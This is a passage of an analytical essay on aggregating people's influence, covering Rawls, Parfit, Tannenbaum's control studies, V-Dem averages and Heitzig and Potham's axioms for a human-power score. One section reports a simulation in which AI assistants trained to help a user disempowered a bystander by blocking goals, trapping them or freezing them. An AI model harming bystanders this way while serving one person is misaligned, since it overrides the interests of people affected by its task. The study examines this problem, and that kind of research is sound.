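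### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. A prudent person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, for instance by spending years on training that closes off other work. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one person to a whole society and "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The trainee gives up options for their own benefit, whereas in Concentration nine people lose options and a tenth benefits. Nozick likewise objected that a person used for someone else's benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

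*Separateness of Persons*, co-written by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, gives several replies. One is that rejecting every uncompensated loss would rule out far more than utilitarianism. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that it is sometimes right to impose a loss on one person to benefit another. This shows that uncompensated losses can be justified, but it does little to justify Concentration, where the people with the least influence lose so that the person with the most can gain.

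If options could be transferred like money, the winner could compensate the losers by giving each of the other nine people 14 options, and would still have 898. Everyone would then have at least as many options as in Present, so there would be no losses to offset. But the other nine benefit only if the winner actually makes the transfer.

Another reply is that a defender of the total rule can still value each person separately. Suppose Connie has enough anti-venom for only one of two poisoned people. If she felt as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens, she would be treating them as interchangeable containers of well-being. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* defends a form of utilitarianism that avoids this mistake by making each person's well-being a separate good. On this view, Connie should feel torn and regret the death she could not prevent, even though she had no stronger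 reason to save one person than the other. A defender of the total rule could likewise prefer Concentration while regretting each of the nine losses separately. This answers the charge that the nine don't matter individually, but the rule still ranks Concentration higher.

Chappell replies to the objection in *Separate people have independent value*, arguing that only views that add people up fully respect their separateness, because only on those views is the torture of five people five times as bad as the torture of one. Many people would similarly say that two people losing all choice, as in Gain with exclusion, is twice as bad as one person losing all choice. Those who do are already adding up losses across people.

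Parfit's argument about minutes and years gives stronger support to the premise that amounts add up. Suppose we always prefer giving one person an extra year of life to giving any number of others an extra minute each. If we act on this preference once for each member of a community of just over a million people, everyone gains a year, or about half a million minutes. If we had instead given everyone else a minute each time, each person would have gained about a million minutes, or two years. Refusing to add up small benefits would therefore leave everyone worse off.

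The argument works because everyone gets a turn as the person who could receive the large benefit. If the ten people took turns as the winner in Concentration, each would have 1,024 options a tenth of the time and 2 options the rest of the time. Some might prefer that to always having 16, but in Concentration the same person always wins. *Separateness of Persons* also defends Parfit's view with a case closer to Concentration, in which it would not be good to take a dollar from each of a billion poor people and give a billion dollars to someone who was already wealthy. The total amount of money doesn't change, so the problem must be who gains and who loses. Parfit still added up benefits but gave them more weight when they go to people who are worse off, so he rejected the premise that equal amounts count equally.

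### Whether influence is a fixed stock

If one person's gain in influence always equalled other people's losses, every situation would have the same total, and the total rule would rank them all as equal. The philosopher Hillel Steiner's view of freedom suggests such a balance. According to a blogger's summary in *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), Steiner thinks a person is free to do something only if they possess, or could possess, the physical things the action requires. If other people possess those things, their freedom to act implies that the person is unfree.

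This reasoning suits things that only one person can use at a time, such as a field or a meeting room. It is weaker for outcomes people can rely on, which also depend on how they organise their use of things. Two farmers who share a tractor on alternate days can both count on ploughing before the rain, but neither could count on it if they fought over the tractor every morning.

Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, reported evidence that the amount of control in an organisation can vary. Researchers asked members how much say each level of the hierarchy had, often on a five-point scale, and plotted the average answers from the top level to the bottom. On this control graph, the height of the curve shows the total amount of control and its slope shows how the levels share it, and either can change without the other. The table shows ratings by workers in an old power plant and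 in a newer, more automated one, from a study by Floyd Mann and Richard Hoffman.

| Level | Old plant | New plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |

The three ratings add up to 9.62 in the old plant and 11.11 in the new one. The increases for workers and foremen were statistically significant, while the front office's rating hardly changed. If the total amount of control were fixed, the front office would have had to lose what the workers and foremen gained.

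Most of the organisations that Tannenbaum discusses showed a similar pattern. Rensis Likert compared 31 departments of an industrial service company that did essentially the same work. Employees in the most productive third reported more influence for themselves, their supervisors and their managers than those in the least productive third. The same was true of sales agents and their superiors in 20 insurance agencies with high sales compared with 20 with low sales. In over a hundred local branches of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, members of effective branches had more control than members of ineffective ones, and leaders had no less. The two more effective of four trade unions had the most total control. In the least effective union, neither members nor leaders had much say, which gives some support to the reply that disempowering the many can leave leaders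 with less influence too.

The evidence linking total control to performance was mixed even in 1962. A study of 30 car dealerships found no relationship between the two. In an experiment at a large clerical organisation, about 200 clerks gained a say over work assignments, holidays, breaks and overtime. Their productivity rose, and they did not report that their superiors had lost control. Productivity also rose in another group, whose control the company had reduced, but its morale and loyalty fell.

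Most of these studies compared organisations at one time, so they can't rule out that people in a successful department feel more influential because the department is doing well. Tannenbaum's 1968 collection of control studies includes a chapter by Ephraim Yuchtman on whether control in an insurance company is "cause or effect". After two decades of work with the control graph, it was still unclear how members' ratings relate to more objective measures of control. Adding the ratings together also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, as it does in other surveys.

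The more important limitation for the offsetting argument is that control in these studies means affecting what other people do, which is different from having options. Tannenbaum writes that people are less free the more others determine their behaviour, and that a member who gains influence "controls more, he is not controlled less". In the effective union with high total control, members behaved more alike than in the ineffective one, because they accepted more pressure to conform. Two colleagues who each gain a veto over the other's plans both have more control, but each may be able to do less. The studies are therefore strong evidence that the total amount of control is not fixed, but weaker evidence that everyone's options can grow together.

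### An assistant that serves one person

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how often helping one person reduces another person's influence. In the simulation, a user and a bystander move around a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes in the way. Each tries to reach their own goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them succeeds. An AI assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes, and its training takes no account of the bystander.

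Yang and colleagues measured empowerment as the information that an agent's actions carry about where it will be three steps later. They called the bystander disempowered if it had less empowerment under the trained assistant than under one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability and trained assistants with two objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

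| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, but they did so in several ways. One assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then sat on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The 96 per cent came from assistants that learned to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move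 randomly, so they had less reason to freeze the bystander.

These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The layout generator blocks the user in with boxes at the start and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route, so the assistant can do a lot to help the user and the bystander often has empowerment to lose. The paper counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were random could produce rates near 50 per cent, as in several cells of the table. The gap between 27 and 96 per cent is more informative, because it arose between assistants with the same abilities but different objectives.

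Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Suppose each choice that helps the user and harms the bystander reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and the trained assistant makes η more such choices than the random one, counting later choices for less. If η × δ exceeds everything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. The gains and losses here belong to the same person, so Rawls's objection to offsetting them does not apply.

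They then tested the total rule by training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. In 52 per cent of these 106, the summed objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer than when the assistant served only the user.

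Including the bystander in the sum protected them in about half the layouts, which supports the defenders' claim that the total counts everyone. But the summed objective still allows the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment if the user gains more than the bystander loses, which may be one reason the other layouts showed no significant improvement. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know which actions each of them can take, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic.

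## Average influence and changes in population

For a fixed number of people, the total rule and the average rule always give the same ranking, because dividing two sums by the same number can't change which is larger. The ten people average 104.2 options in Concentration, 51.4 in Gain with exclusion, 16 in Present and 8 in Shared decline, the same order as their totals. The objection that the total lets a few people's gains offset many people's losses therefore applies equally to the average.

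The rules separate when the number of people changes. Compare Present with a situation in which twenty people have 12 options each.

| Situation | People | Options each | Total options | Average options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 16 | 160 | 16 |
| Larger population | 20 | 12 | 240 | 12 |

The total rule ranks the larger population first, and the average rule ranks it second. The two rules still disagree when influence is measured in bits, since the larger population has a total of 71.7 and an average of 3.6, while the smaller has a total of 40 and an average of 4.

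Comparisons of this kind are hard to avoid, because a society fifty years from now will differ from today's in size and include many people who do not exist yet. Some philosophers reject such comparisons because they deny that an outcome can be better or worse in any impersonal sense. Parfit (2016) replies that, on their view, a world in which everyone's life was full of suffering would be no worse than one in which everyone had a very good life. Similarly, someone who refused to compare the influence of different populations could not say that people in a future without any choices were less empowered than people are now.

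### Large populations with little influence each

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examined the principle that the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. Under this principle, a large enough increase in the number of people can make up for any loss in the quality of their lives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Repugnant Conclusion*). This implies that, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living" (Parfit, quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*), a conclusion Parfit found repugnant.

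The total rule has the same consequence for influence. Ten billion people with 16 options each have 40 billion bits between them, so 41 billion people with 2 options each rank higher. If influence is counted in options instead of bits, a person with no choice still counts for one, so 161 such people rank above the ten people in Present. Subtracting one option from everybody would reverse this ranking, so the total rule needs a meaningful zero when the number of people varies.

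Rejecting the total rule does not dispose of the problem, because Parfit also reached the conclusion by steps that do not mention totals. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, sets them out for well-being, and the numbers here adapt them to influence:

1. Start with ten people who have 16 options each.
2. Add ten people with 6 options each, without affecting the first ten. If the newcomers' lives are worth living, it is hard to say that adding them made things worse.
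3. Now suppose that all twenty have 12 options instead. The total rises from 220 to 240, the average rises from 11 to 12, and everyone is equal, so this looks like an improvement.

If step 2 makes things no worse and step 3 makes them better, twenty people with 12 options each must be better than ten people with 16 each. The next round adds another twenty people with 5 options each, then gives all forty people 9. Further rounds lead towards an enormous population in which each person has hardly any choice.

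Step 2 is much weaker for influence than for well-being. It relies on the newcomers having lives worth living, which a count of options doesn't show. For example, a bonded labourer who may choose between two masters has 2 options. One can also consistently hold that the newcomers' lives are good and that a society in which half the people have 6 options is less empowered per person than one in which everyone has 16.

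In another respect, the total rule does worse with influence than with well-being. Well-being can be negative, so adding people who suffer badly enough lowers the total. Influence can't be negative, because nobody has fewer than zero options, so adding a person lowers total influence only if the others lose more than the newcomer has. An agency that tried to maximise total influence would therefore have a standing reason to favour population growth.

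Whether total influence is a problematic measure depends largely on how it is used. A population of 41 billion having more influence altogether than a smaller one is no more repugnant than a large country having a larger economy than a small one. The total becomes a problem when someone treats it as a goal or as evidence that people are empowered.

### Leaving out the least influential

The average rule ranks ten billion people with 16 options each above any number of people with 2 options each. Its weakness is that the average rises when people with little influence disappear. Removing the two excluded people from Gain with exclusion raises the average from 51.4 options to 64, although nobody has gained anything. Removing the nine losers from Concentration raises it from 104.2 to 1,024. Under the total rule, removing the two excluded people lowers the sum only from 514 options to 512, and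 the sum in bits is 48 whether or not they exist.

The same objection applies to average well-being, which would rise if everyone below the average died. It is at least as serious for average influence, because a government can remove people from the statistic without killing them, by revoking their citizenship or defining the population to exclude prisoners, migrants or people in institutions. Heitzig and Potham expect that, in very large settings, their approach will raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human.

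A statistician can prevent this by dividing by the original ten people, even if some are gone. The average for Gain with exclusion would then fall from 51.4 to 51.2 when the two people vanish, which is at least a change in the right direction. But the correction doesn't help with births. If an eleventh person joins Gain with exclusion with 32 options, twice what anyone has in Present, the average falls to 49.6 although nobody has lost anything. This objection applies to influence in the same way as to well-being.

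### Critical levels and other compromises

Philosophers have looked for rules between the total and the average. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, describes variable value theories, which behave like the total rule in small populations and like the average rule in large ones. One such rule multiplies the average by a number that grows with the population but levels off, such as 100*n* / (100 + *n*) for *n* people. Ten people with 16 options each then score 145 and twenty with 12 each score 200, so the larger group wins. Ten million people with 16 options each score about 1,600 and twenty million with 12 each score about 1,200, so the smaller group wins. A ministry using this rule could prefer the larger of two villages but the smaller of two countries, even if the figures per person were the same. For humanity as a whole, it would in effect be using the average.

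A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount from each person's figure before adding up:

V = (x₁ − c) + (x₂ − c) + … + (xₙ − c)

Here x is a person's influence and c is the critical level. A new person with more than c raises the score, a new person with less lowers it, and a new person with exactly c makes no difference. For a fixed population the rule ranks situations just as the total rule does. With c at 10 options, Present scores 10 × 6 = 60 and the population of twenty scores 20 × 2 = 40, so Present ranks first. With c at 5 the order reverses, and at 8 the two tie. (In Heitzig and Potham's formula, every added person with finite influence lowers the score, however high their influence.)

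In *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*, Subramanian (2023) discusses rules of this kind as a way to avoid Parfit's conclusion. Parfit points out that supporters of these rules still accept a weaker form of it. With c at 10, 61 people with 11 options each score 61 and outrank the ten people in Present. Supporters may find this tolerable if 11 options give people a decent degree of control.

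A second drawback of the critical-level rule is harder to accept. Suppose the population of Present must grow in one of two ways. Adding ten people with 6 options each lowers the score by 40, while adding two people with no choice lowers it by only 18, so the rule prefers adding the two. The average rule does too, because adding the two gives an average of 13.5 and adding the ten gives 11. Philosophers call the well-being version of this problem the Sadistic Conclusion, since a critical-level rule can prefer adding a few people whose lives are worse than nothing to adding many whose lives are worth living but fall below the critical level. The problem is somewhat milder for influence, because even a person with no choice may be glad to be alive.

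Critical-level rules partly share the average rule's weakness. With c at 10, the score for Gain with exclusion rises from 414 to 432 when its two excluded people disappear.

The choice of c is less constrained for influence than for well-being. Well-being has a natural reference point, the level below which a life is not worth living, and the debate is about how far above it the critical level should be. The corresponding point for influence is having no choice, but people disagree about whether adding someone slightly above it makes a society more empowered. Because the ranking of the populations of ten and twenty depends on whether c is above or below 8, anyone who publishes such a score should also publish c.

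### The median person

The average may not be close to anyone's actual influence. In Concentration, it is 104.2 options, although nine people have 2 and one has 1,024. The median is the middle value when people are ranked by influence or, with ten people, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values.

| Situation | Average options | Median options | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 16 | 16 | 4 |
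| Concentration | 104.2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Shared decline | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Gain with exclusion | 51.4 | 64 | 4.8 |

The median ranks Concentration last, as the average in bits does. Like maximin, the median ranks the four situations the same way in options and in bits.

The median achieves this by depending only on the people in the middle. In Gain with exclusion, two more people could lose all choice and the median would still be 64. Worse, a majority can raise the median by taking options from a minority. Suppose that in Present four people lose 15 options each, and the other six share those 60 options equally. The four now have one option each, and so no choice, while the six have 26 each. The total is still 160, but the median has risen from 16 to 26. The arithmetic would be the same for well-being, but it matters more for influence, because a majority with the power to make the rules could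 make this change itself.

Comparing the average with the median recovers some of the lost information. An average far above the median, as in Concentration, points to a few people with very high influence. An average below the median, as in Gain with exclusion, points to a group with far less influence than the rest. Neither figure shows how large that group is or how little influence its members have.

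### Averaging over countries or over people

Anyone who publishes an average has to decide what to average over. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Gothenburg scores countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with checks on government and the rule of law. The index describes a country's institutions, so it is only a rough guide to what any one citizen can do. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) averages these scores in several ways. In the table, the 2025 levels for people and for economic output are calculated from the peaks and falls given in the report.

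| World average weighted by | Level in 2025 | Fall since the peak | Comparison with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each country counts once) | 0.37 | 10% from 0.41 in 2012 | Back to 1995 |
| Population | About 0.27 | 30% from 0.39 in 2003 | Back to 1978 |
| Economic output | About 0.38 | Over 36% from 0.60 in 2000 | Lowest in over 50 years |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from a few very populous countries with low scores. India scores 0.26 and China 0.04. Together they have over a third of the world's people but are only 2 of the 179 countries in the index. Pakistan scores 0.18 and Indonesia 0.30. Seychelles, which scores 0.68, has the same weight as India in the first row but almost none in the second.

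India also accounts for part of the decline, but not all of it. According to IntelliNews' *State of global democracy*, V-Dem's 2025 edition found that the population-weighted level would be back at its 1990 level even without India's downgrade. In South and Central Asia, the average across countries is low but fairly stable, while the population-weighted average has fallen to its 1976 level, the most severe decline of any region.

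Nord and colleagues emphasize the population-weighted figures more because democracy is rule by the people, and they do not think that advances in small countries make up for declines in large ones. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators disagree in a commentary in the same volume. They prefer to weight each country equally, and warn that very large countries may be driving much of the reported trend. For example, the United States' score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, which by itself lowers the population-weighted average by about 0.008 but the country average by only 0.001. Population weighting also magnifies errors in large countries' scores. If experts misjudged India by 0.05, the population-weighted average would be off by about 0.009 and the country average by 0.0003.

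The population-weighted average better shows how much influence people have, since it gives each person the same weight wherever they live. The country average shows how governments are changing. The investigators' warning is a good reason not to read a fall in the population-weighted average as a change in most countries.

Both averages can also change when no country's institutions have changed. Suppose ten people live in a country that scores 0.8 and ten in one that scores 0.2, so the average over people is 0.5. If the second country's population doubles, the average falls to 0.4, although nobody's score has dropped. Population growth doesn't affect the average over countries, but new borders can. If China split into ten states that each scored 0.04, the average over countries would fall from 0.37 to 0.36. Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) offers both versions of V-Dem's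 figures. Its default value for the world is the average over countries, and the average over people is in a separate series marked as population-weighted.

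## Giving extra weight to people with little influence

An average over people gives everyone the same weight, so one more option counts the same no matter who receives it. Under a prioritarian rule, an extra option counts more the less influence the recipient already has. The idea comes from the ethics of well-being. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit called it the Priority View and defined it as the claim that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are".

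Adler writes the view as a formula. Each person's well-being *x* goes through a function *g*, and the rule adds up the results:

V = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)

The function always rises, so every gain counts for something, but it rises more and more slowly, as the square root does.

Parfit did not say how quickly the weights should fall. He thought large enough benefits to better-off people could outweigh benefits to worse-off people, and that deciding what is large enough takes judgement. A measure of influence based on his view has to use specific numerical weights instead of relying on judgement in each case.

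### Priority and equality

Prioritarians and egalitarians often support the same policies for different reasons. Egalitarians of the kind Parfit discusses think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians care how badly off a person is, regardless of how well off others are. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

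He also imagines a world divided into two halves that do not know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. The second case has a lower average, 145 instead of 150, but an egalitarian can still prefer it because it contains no inequality. Someone who objects to inequality only when a person has caused it unjustly cannot prefer it for that reason, since neither half did anything to the other. A prioritarian can prefer it because a gain of 45 for the worse-off half may matter more than a loss of 55 for the better-off half.

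The Levelling Down Objection applies to egalitarians but not to prioritarians, who can call a change simply worse when the better off lose and nobody gains. Parfit (2012) argues that egalitarians cannot escape the objection by judging such a change worse on balance, because a moral theory can also be wrong about what makes an outcome better in any respect. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view.

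The two views also differ over people who might never exist. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien, 2026) discusses a case in which one outcome intuitively seems better than another. Prioritarians can explain why, but egalitarians seemingly cannot. The philosopher Michael Otsuka found the case, although he is one of the Priority View's best-known critics.

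### One person's risks and several people's shares

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the Priority View treats a risk to one person the same way as a conflict between several people. Their argument concerns well-being but is easy to restate for influence.

Suppose Ana has an even chance of ending up with 2 options or with 16, and before the outcome is known, a helper must choose whether to raise the 2 to 4 or the 16 to 64. Ana averages 3 bits with the first kind of help and 3.5 with the second. Nobody else is involved, so a helper who cares only about Ana's prospects has a reason to choose the second. Now suppose instead that Ana will certainly have 2 options and Ben will certainly have 16. The first kind of help would go to Ana and the second to Ben, and Ana can now complain if the larger gain goes to Ben, who is already ahead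 of her.

A prioritarian who weights each outcome by how bad it is usually gives the same answer in both cases. Under the square-root rule applied to bits, for example, the first help scores 1.41 + 2 = 3.41 and the second scores 1 + 2.45 = 3.45, whether the two figures are for Ana's two possible futures or for Ana and Ben. With weights that fall a little faster, the first help scores higher in both cases. No choice of weights makes the rule both favour Ana over Ben and give her the better gamble when she is alone. The critics conclude that the view ignores the separateness of persons, which was Rawls's complaint about utilitarianism.

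*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. The view may overlook the unity of the individual, in that good and bad possible futures can belong to the same person, but this does not straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributing things between people.

The objection is also weaker for influence than for well-being, because it needs a scale on which the prospect with the higher average is better for Ana herself. Philosophers can construct such a scale for well-being from the gambles that people would accept for their own sake, but bits are not based on such gambles. Ana might reasonably prefer to avoid the risk of having only 2 options, even if that meant giving up a chance of having 64.

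### Whether influence deserves the same priority

Heitzig and Potham start from the claim that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all defend a duty to empower others, especially people with little power. This duty gives a reason to help such people, but it leaves open whether an equal gain in influence matters more when it goes to them.

Whether to give extra weight to people with little influence depends partly on why influence matters. People who value it as a means to living well should give extra weight to those with few options only if an additional option benefits them more than it benefits others. Parfit describes similar reasoning in utilitarian arguments for equal resources. Money usually does more good for the poor, but where it would do more for the rich, utilitarians would give it to the rich. The Priority View has no such exceptions, because the extra weight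 it gives the worse off does not depend on the size of the benefit. People who think everyone should have a say in their own life, whatever good it does them, can hold this stricter view about influence.

The person with the least influence may not be the worst off. A prince whose family decides everything for him could have 2 options and every comfort, while a destitute traveller has 30. Giving extra weight to people with little influence would favour the prince. Parfit suggested that the Priority View could be a complete moral view, but a priority for influence could not be one because it would leave out the traveller's misery.

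Levelling down is also less absurd for influence than for well-being, since one person's influence can threaten another's. The figures already reflect part of this threat, because Heitzig and Potham calculate each person's chances by averaging over everything that other people might want. A ruler who could confiscate houses therefore lowers his subjects' figures even if he is kind. Taking this power from him would raise their figures, so a prioritarian could welcome the change without valuing equality. Someone who would welcome it even if nobody else's figure rose must also value equality.

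### Nine axioms and one formula

Heitzig and Potham list nine requirements, or axioms, for combining people's individual power *I*, measured in bits, into a score *P* for the whole population, and they prove that only one family of formulas meets them. They do not assume a prioritarian rule.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P0 Individualism | P depends only on each person's individual power. |
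| P1 Anonymity | It does not matter who has which amount. |
| P2 Improvement | P rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses, and it never jumps when power changes slightly. |
| P3 Independence | A person with the same power in two situations does not affect how the two compare. |
| P4 Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. |
| P5 Delay invariance | Scaling down everyone's chances of attaining goals by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. |
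| P6 Inequality aversion | Moving bits from a more to a less powerful person, without reversing their order, raises P. |
| P7 Limited trade-off | No gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another person who started with the same power. |
| P8 Composition | If there is only one person, P over two unconnected settings is the sum of P in each. |

P3 makes the result prioritarian instead of egalitarian. Suppose Ana and Ben could have either 12 and 4 options or 9 each, while Carla's number stays the same. Under P3, Carla's number doesn't affect which outcome is better, whether it is 1 or 1,000. An egalitarian might disagree, because Carla's number affects how far Ana and Ben are from everyone else.

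The proof takes four steps:

1. Given P0 to P3, anyone can calculate the score by converting each person's power into a number *f(I)*, adding up these numbers and applying a rising function to the sum.
2. By P4, a person with unlimited power contributes zero. Since *f* rises with power, everybody else contributes a negative number.
3. P5 leaves three possible shapes for *f*: one that rises faster and faster, a straight line, and one that levels off. P6 rules out the first two, and so does P7, so either is enough.
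4. P8 determines the final function, which is minus a logarithm.

The result is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

where ξ (xi) is the inequality aversion parameter, any number above zero. Since *I* is in bits, a person with *x* reliable options adds 1/x^ξ to the sum in brackets. The sum therefore measures how disempowered people are, and the minus sign makes P higher when the sum is smaller. P can be negative, in which case Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of it as an amount of disempowerment.

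P4 is more restrictive than the proof suggests. Of the three shapes in the third step, only the one that levels off lets a person with unlimited power contribute zero, so P4 and P5 already exclude the other two. Dropping P6 and P7 would therefore not help a critic who finds the aversion to inequality too strong. Heitzig and Potham want strong aversion because they mainly worry about human disempowerment, and they deliberately give the most powerful people a weight that shrinks to zero as their power grows.

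P7 also goes beyond Parfit, who allowed large enough benefits to better-off people to outweigh any loss to worse-off people. A rule can be prioritarian without P7's limit, as the square-root rule is. Under that rule, if one person went from 4 options to none, the total would fall by 2 points, and another person going from 4 options to 16 would make up for it.

### What the inequality aversion parameter does

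When ξ is 1, the sum is 1/x added over everyone. For a fixed population, ranking by P is then the same as ranking by the harmonic mean, which is the number of people divided by that sum.

| Situation | Sum of 1/x | P | Harmonic mean of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.625 | 0.68 | 16 |
| Concentration | 4.501 | −2.17 | 2.2 |
| Shared decline | 1.25 | −0.32 | 8 |
| Gain with exclusion | 2.125 | −1.09 | 4.7 |

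The winner's 1,024 options barely raise the harmonic mean above 2, the value it would have if all ten people had 2 options. The winner adds only about 0.001 to the sum of reciprocals, while the other nine add 4.5. In Gain with exclusion, the two people without any choice contribute 2 of the total 2.125.

Changing ξ changes the ranking. For each situation, the next table gives the number of options that would produce the same score if all ten people had that many. When ξ is 1, this number is the harmonic mean.

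| Situation | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Concentration | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Shared decline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gain with exclusion | 18.4 | 11.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

At very low values of ξ, the ranking is the same as for total bits, with Gain with exclusion first. Present overtakes it when ξ passes about 0.32, Shared decline when ξ passes 2/3, and Concentration when ξ passes about 2.17. Each person without any choice adds 1 to the sum whatever ξ is, so the two excluded people in Gain with exclusion always add 2. The nine people with 2 options in Concentration add 9/2^ξ, which falls as ξ rises and reaches 2 at about 2.17. Above that value, the ranking is the same as under maximin, and the rule approaches maximin as ξ grows.

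If ξ is below 2.17, two people with no choice count as less bad than nine people with a single yes-or-no choice each. Reasonable people could disagree about this, and the axioms do not settle it, since every positive ξ satisfies them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the earlier paper by the same pair, chooses ξ = 1. It says that, at this value, taking one option from a person with many can be offset by giving two more to someone with the same number, or five more to someone with twice as many. If Ana drops from 16 options to 15, for instance, Ben can make up for it by going from 16 to 18, or from 32 to 37.

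Heitzig and Potham expect a system that follows their formula to divide resources equally in most cases, unless power rises much faster than resources do. Suppose Ana and Ben both have no choice, and a training course would give one of them 2 bits, but half the course would give only half a bit. The option with the lower sum ranks higher. With ξ at 1, the sum is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 if Ana takes the whole course and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if they each take half, so the whole course ranks higher. With ξ at 3, the sums are 1.02 and 0.71, so splitting the course ranks higher, although it produces half as many bits.

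### Protecting a person's last choice

The earlier paper uses ξ = 1 because it is the smallest value at which one other person's gains can never make up for someone losing their last yes-or-no choice. Suppose Ana and Ben have 2 options each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ana is left with 1 option, she alone adds 1. Ben still adds something, however powerful he becomes, so the sum rises above 1 and the score falls.

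This protection can fail when a second person also benefits. If Ana, Ben and Carla have 2 options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If Ana loses her choice while Ben and Carla go from 2 options to 4, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5 again. Any further gain to Ben or Carla would lower the sum, so the change would count as an improvement.

Heitzig and Potham prove the general result as a corollary. If one person drops from 1 bit to 0, and *k* other people start with 1 bit each, then no gains to those *k* people can make up for the loss as long as

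k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Before the change, the *k* + 1 people together add (k + 1)/2^ξ to the sum, and the condition ensures that this amount is at most 1. Afterwards, the person without a choice adds 1 and the others add a positive amount, so together they add more than 1.

| ξ | Number of people (k) whose gains can never offset the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 33 | About 8.6 billion |

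Protecting one person's last choice against gains to 8 billion others thus requires a ξ of about 33. At that value, 8 billion people with 2 options each add a total of 0.93 to the sum, less than a single person with no choice adds. A world in which everyone has one yes-or-no choice would rank above a world in which one person has no choice, however many options everyone else has.

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their requirements, and this corollary in particular, may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have the final say over at least some matters, whatever others stand to gain. The formula fits this idea imperfectly because P5 makes the protection work the same way at every level of power. With ξ at 1, a person who drops from 1,024 options to 512 is as well protected against another person with 1,024 as Ana is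 against Ben. With ξ at 33, no gains to seven people with 16 options could make up for an eighth dropping from 16 to 15, though few people would consider having a sixteenth option a minimal right.

A high ξ also makes the score very sensitive to measurement errors. With ξ at 33, an error of a tenth of a bit in one person's figure changes that person's contribution to the sum almost tenfold. Estimates of real people's options are unlikely to be that accurate, so the score would largely reflect errors in the figures of the people who appear to have the least influence.

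### Newcomers

Oddly, adding a person to the population can lower P even if nobody loses influence. If an eleventh person with 16 options joins the ten in Present, the sum rises from 10/16 to 11/16 and P falls from 0.68 to 0.54, although the newcomer has as much influence as everyone else. This follows from the formula, but Heitzig and Potham say only that they expect problems of population ethics.

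This follows from P4 and P2 together. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, so by the improvement axiom, adding the same person with less power must lower it. Since every real person has limited power, adding anyone real lowers the score. In the terms of critical-level rules, the critical level is infinite.

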